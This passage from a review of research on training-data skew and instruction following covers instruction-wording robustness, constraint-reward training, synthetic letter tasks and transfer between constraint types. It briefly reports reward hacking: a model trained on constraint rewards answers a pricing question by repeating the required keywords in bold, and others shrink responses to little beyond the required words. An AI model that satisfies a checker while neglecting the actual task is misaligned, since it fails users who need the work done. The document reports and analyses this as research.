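Most of the evidence so far compares a common item with a rare one, so some other difference between the items could always explain the gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two copies of a model on different data and asking both the same questions, so that each question is equally hard for both. The copies must match in everything else, but the LENS study, which also trained models on different prompts, used training sets that differed in topic, style and users at once.

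Pretraining a leading model twice would be too expensive, so researchers use small models or change only the last stage of training. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks retained rare tasks that smaller ones lost, so an effect in a small model may be weaker or absent in a larger one. A gain from extra examples also doesn't prove that rarity caused the original failures, since practice can improve tasks that are hard for other reasons.

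### Wordings seen and not seen in training

An early study came close to this design by changing the test instructions instead of the training data. Some models had been trained on public collections of instructions, so researchers could look up which wordings a model had seen. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for standard benchmark tasks, then tested five models on the same questions with both the training wordings and the new ones.

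All five models were less accurate with new wordings, by 2.2 to 5.6 points on average. Among Flan-T5 models, the drop did not seem to shrink as size rose from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Some groups of tasks showed drops of more than 10 points. The largest was 15.7 points, for Alpaca 7B on sorting items into several categories, but that group contained only two tasks. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on checking claims against evidence and rose slightly on identifying languages. T0++'s drop of 11.4 points on another group also came mostly from a single task.

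The best-known result comes from a smaller test of the largest Flan-T5 model on seven tasks. The table shows its average accuracy in percent.

| Instruction | Seen in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For the most similar training task | yes | 60.5 |
| For a different task with the same answer format | yes | 57.4 |
| Written by the students | no | 56.8 |
| Written by the task's designer | no | 56.4 |
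| Nonsense | no | 39.3 |
| For the most similar training task, but negated | no | 30.0 |

On average, the model scored higher with wrong instructions it had seen than with right ones it hadn't. But the margins were only 0.6 and 1.0 points, while scores varied by about two points from one wording to another. The wrong instructions beat the students' on four of the seven tasks and the designers' on three. The safer conclusion is that the two kinds worked about equally well. That is still surprising, although the questions and answer options probably revealed much of what the model had to do.

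Sun and colleagues also found that training on more varied wording was not enough by itself to improve the models. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase about 1,000 training examples and continued training two of the models on the results. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models worse, even on new wordings, where Flan-T5 3B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 42.3% on one benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.7% when they instead froze the model's weights, trained a short added prefix, and penalised differences between its answers to paraphrases of the same instruction.

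### Rewarding a model for obeying constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, varied both the amount and the kind of training. In their reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a program checks whether each response meets the constraints, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The training prompts used IFEval's constraints and the 29 that Ai2 released for training, but none of IFBench's. IFEval therefore tested the model on constraints it had seen in training, while IFBench tested it on new ones.

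According to the paper's introduction, this training raised Tülu 3 8B from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The 45.9 is probably an error, because the results table lists 44.6 and 45.9 appears elsewhere as another model's score. The starting scores are also those of the finished Tülu 3, but training began from an earlier version, which the table below uses as the baseline. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model judges responses to general requests.

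| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model improved by 19.1 points on constraints it had not been trained on. On IFBench's word constraints, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But only the templates of the test constraints were new. Many of these constraints need basic skills, such as copying and counting, that the researchers had designed the training constraints to teach.

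The gain on IFBench came with a 12-point drop on AlpacaEval, and some responses met the constraints while ignoring the task. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and several highlighted sections. The model answered by repeating the keywords in bold. To prevent this, the researchers added a second reward for general quality. AlpacaEval recovered almost fully, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt. Even so, much of the first gain may have come from neglecting the task, which would not help users who need the task done as well as the constraints met.

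The training method mattered as well as the data. In a separate comparison, the researchers used the same prompts for reinforcement learning and for preference training, which paired responses that met every constraint with ones that didn't. Preference training lowered the IFEval score slightly, to 79.67, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.65. If adding examples of a rare request doesn't help, the training method may be the reason.

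Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, extended the reward to constraints that a program can't easily check. Programs checked length, format and keywords, while a language model judged content and style. The researchers trained a version of Tülu 3 that had gone through instruction tuning but not preference training, and its IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. The model improved on most kinds of constraint in IFEval, including kinds absent from its training data, though it improved more on those it was trained on. When the researchers rewarded only what programs could check, its score reached only 74.7%.

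The AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, so training on constraints doesn't have to make responses worse. Different starting scores may explain part of the contrast with Pyatkin and colleagues' result, because a model at 7.9 has much more room to improve than one at 33.5. A judge that checks content also makes it harder to earn the reward with a string of keywords.

### Training from scratch on strings of letters

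A pretrained model may already have seen examples of whatever researchers want to add to or remove from its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial tasks. Each task starts with a short string of letters and applies two operations in turn. One operation, here called R, shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes the intermediate string before its final answer.

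The researchers trained models on some combinations of operations and tested them on others. The models got 100% of the full solutions right on combinations from training, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and none when the test included an operation missing from training. The table gives separate percentages for the intermediate step and the final answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Step right | Answer right |
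|---|---|---|---|
| R-R, R-S, S-R | S-S | 100 | 0.01 |
| R-S, S-R, S-S | R-R | 100 | 0.01 |
| R-S | S-R | 0 | 100 |
| S-R | R-S | 0 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the models used the order they had learned, but their answers were still right because R and S give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing patterns from training instead of working out what the new task required.

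The first two rows have a simpler explanation. In the first training set, S is always followed by R. A model could ignore the second instruction, learn "after S, do R", and make no mistakes in training. It would then fail exactly as these models did. Similarly, if every training request that mentions layovers asks for few of them, a model could predict the right answer from the word "layovers" alone, without learning what "at least" changes.

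The researchers also tested models trained only on four-letter strings. These models got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the length they were trained on. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. Changes to the letters or the operations lowered accuracy more than changes to the surrounding words.

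One of their experiments comes especially close to testing the skew explanation. They varied the proportions of tasks with different numbers of steps while keeping the total amount of training data the same. A larger share of one-step tasks improved accuracy on those tasks and lowered it on two-step tasks. The test questions stayed the same, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain these changes.

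But most of these experiments compare tasks in the training data with tasks missing from it altogether, whereas the second traveller's request is only rare. A further experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data that included the missing combination, accuracy generally recovered quickly even when that combination made up only about 0.015% of the data. If merely rare requests cause failures in large models, the reason must be something this simple setting lacks, such as competition from thousands of other tasks.

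The study now covers models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. All show similar trends, which partly answers the objection that models trained on letter strings are too small to be a good guide to commercial ones. However, a model with 3 billion parameters that has seen only a few operations on letters still lacks the varied practice that ordinary text provides, so the artificial data may be a bigger limitation than the size of the models.

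Zhao and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the loss on each question lies between 0 and 1, then, apart from a small term for sampling error,

test error ≤ training error + 2 · TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to any set of inputs and answers. In the earlier example of covariate shift, where requests for extra layovers rise from one in ten thousand to half of all requests, TV is 0.4999 if nothing else changes. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 99.98%, even if the model made no mistakes in training. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict that the shift will raise the error rate at all.

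### The same mixture, arranged differently

Other features of the training data matter besides the share of each kind of example. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, fine-tuned models on two versions of a dataset of school mathematics problems. In both versions, half the solutions were in words and half used Python code. One version gave a single method for each problem, and the other gave both.

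The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. When the training data contained one method per problem, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising during training, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts rose and then fell sharply. The models increasingly used only one method for each question. When the data contained both methods for each problem, performance stayed stable and the models continued to use both.

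Nguyen and colleagues argue that models go wrong when their training data shows a choice without the reason for it. They tested this with chains of simple equations in which two paths lead from the starting variable and only one reaches the target. Models trained on solutions that simply began on the right path became confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. The researchers then added a sentence to each solution, listing the variables on the way to the target and naming the branch to take. Trained on these solutions, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 93% of the problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within 32 attempts. This suggests that training examples for unconventional instructions should include the reason for the unusual choice, such as a customer's preference for more stops.

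The same study also tested the effect of opening words, without any new training. The researchers took existing models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models trained on its outputs, and forced their reasoning to start with a particular word. On sums in unusual number bases, like those of Wu and colleagues, starting with "Okay" raised performance "by up to 60%". It is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. From an accuracy of 30%, a rise of 60 percentage points would give 90%, while a relative increase of 60% would give 48%.

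In one example, a model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it worked through the columns once and answered 116. When its response began with "Okay", it checked its work in base 10 and reached the correct answer, 146. The model had the skill but didn't use it by default, which supports the explanation that models often start with the wrong method. More checking didn't always help, since a smaller model with the same opening rejected Athens as the capital of Greece and chose Thessaloniki.

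These distilled models were trained on a mixture of direct solutions and solutions that include self-checks. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this mixture is why the first word had such a strong effect on which method the models used. They didn't retrain the models on a different mixture, so this part of their argument depends on the similarity to their controlled experiments.

### How many examples a rare concept needs

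If a model leans toward the usual reading, how much training would it take to correct that? Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, offer a theory. They treat fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, much as McCoy and colleagues treat answering a prompt. A concept's *prior barrier* compares the pretrained model's support for that concept with its support for the strongest rival:

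B = log(support for the strongest rival / support for the target)

Each training example adds some evidence for the target, on average at least ε against any rival. When B is positive, the number of extra examples that the theory's guarantee requires is

extra examples = 8 · B / ε

Suppose the model gives "few layovers" 50 times as much support as "many layovers", and each example contributes evidence of 0.1. B is then about 3.9, and the guarantee requires about 313 extra examples. If the ratio were 500 to 1, it would require about 497, so making the usual reading ten times as dominant raises the requirement by only about 60%. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer examples might be enough.

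Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a method for choosing instruction-tuning data. The method groups examples of the desired behaviour into concepts, then scores each candidate example by whether it resembles right responses more than wrong ones. It gives more of a fixed budget to concepts with a high barrier and little coverage so far. It outperformed seven other selection methods in all four combinations of model and budget, and it also outperformed splitting the budget evenly among the concepts.

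This supports using more examples where a model starts at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that rarity caused the disadvantage. The barrier depends on what the pretrained model favours, and the method doesn't measure how often a concept appeared in pretraining, so a concept could have a high barrier because it is rare or because it is easily confused with another.

### Covering the rare case or adding variety

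Extra training on unusual requests could help either because it includes the request used in the test or because more varied practice teaches a model to read every instruction closely. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on requests for extra layovers and another on the same number of requests for high fares or long journeys, then test both on layovers. Nobody appears to have done this, but several of the experiments above are relevant to the question.

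Pyatkin and colleagues kept the constraints the same and changed only the numbers in them. Models trained on a different range from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when they would be tested on 1 to 20, consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better, even though fewer of the examples would have fallen within the test range.

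Another experiment left out one category of constraint from the training data at a time. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out capitalisation or format constraints made almost no difference. Models evidently learn some skills more easily than others from training on different constraints, although the size of each drop also depends on how many test prompts use that category.

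Training removed 59% of Tülu 3's errors on IFEval, whose constraints it had practised, but only 26% on IFBench, whose constraints were new to it. Direct practice was more effective by this measure, though IFBench's constraints are also harder. Tülu 3 gained more points on IFBench, but it also had more errors to correct there, so raw gains can give the wrong impression of how well training transfers.

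A newer experiment found much less transfer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) created document-writing tasks with *scoped* constraints, which apply to one section instead of the whole response. For example, a prompt might ask for an article on ice hockey with only the history section in German. They trained Qwen2.5-7B either on these tasks or on the 29 training constraints released with IFBench. The table gives scores out of 100. The last two tests come from other groups, and neither training set is modelled on them.

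| Test | Before | IFBench's training constraints | LIFT's training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set helped mainly on tests that resembled it, and the changes on the last two tests are small enough to be due to chance. If training on varied constraints taught a model to follow instructions in general, both training sets should have raised all five scores.

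The large gains may also be inflated. During training on IFBench's constraints, the model's median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained little besides the required words. For LIFT, the same judge model helped set both the training reward and the test score, so part of the 40-point gain may reflect that judge's biases.

Training transferred between closely related tasks. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on scoped constraints, on constraints that apply to the whole response, or on a mixture of both. On whole-response tasks, the model scored 60.4 before training, 80.5 after training on scoped constraints alone, and 89.6 after the mixture, so training on the other kind of task brought about 69% of the mixture's gain. On scoped tasks, it scored 69.1 before training, 79.8 after training on whole-response constraints alone, and 91.9 after the mixture, which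 puts the share at about 47%. Both kinds of task used the same types of constraint, much as requests for few and many layovers share most of their steps. By analogy, varied practice might correct a good part of a model's errors on requests for extra layovers, while the rest might need direct examples.
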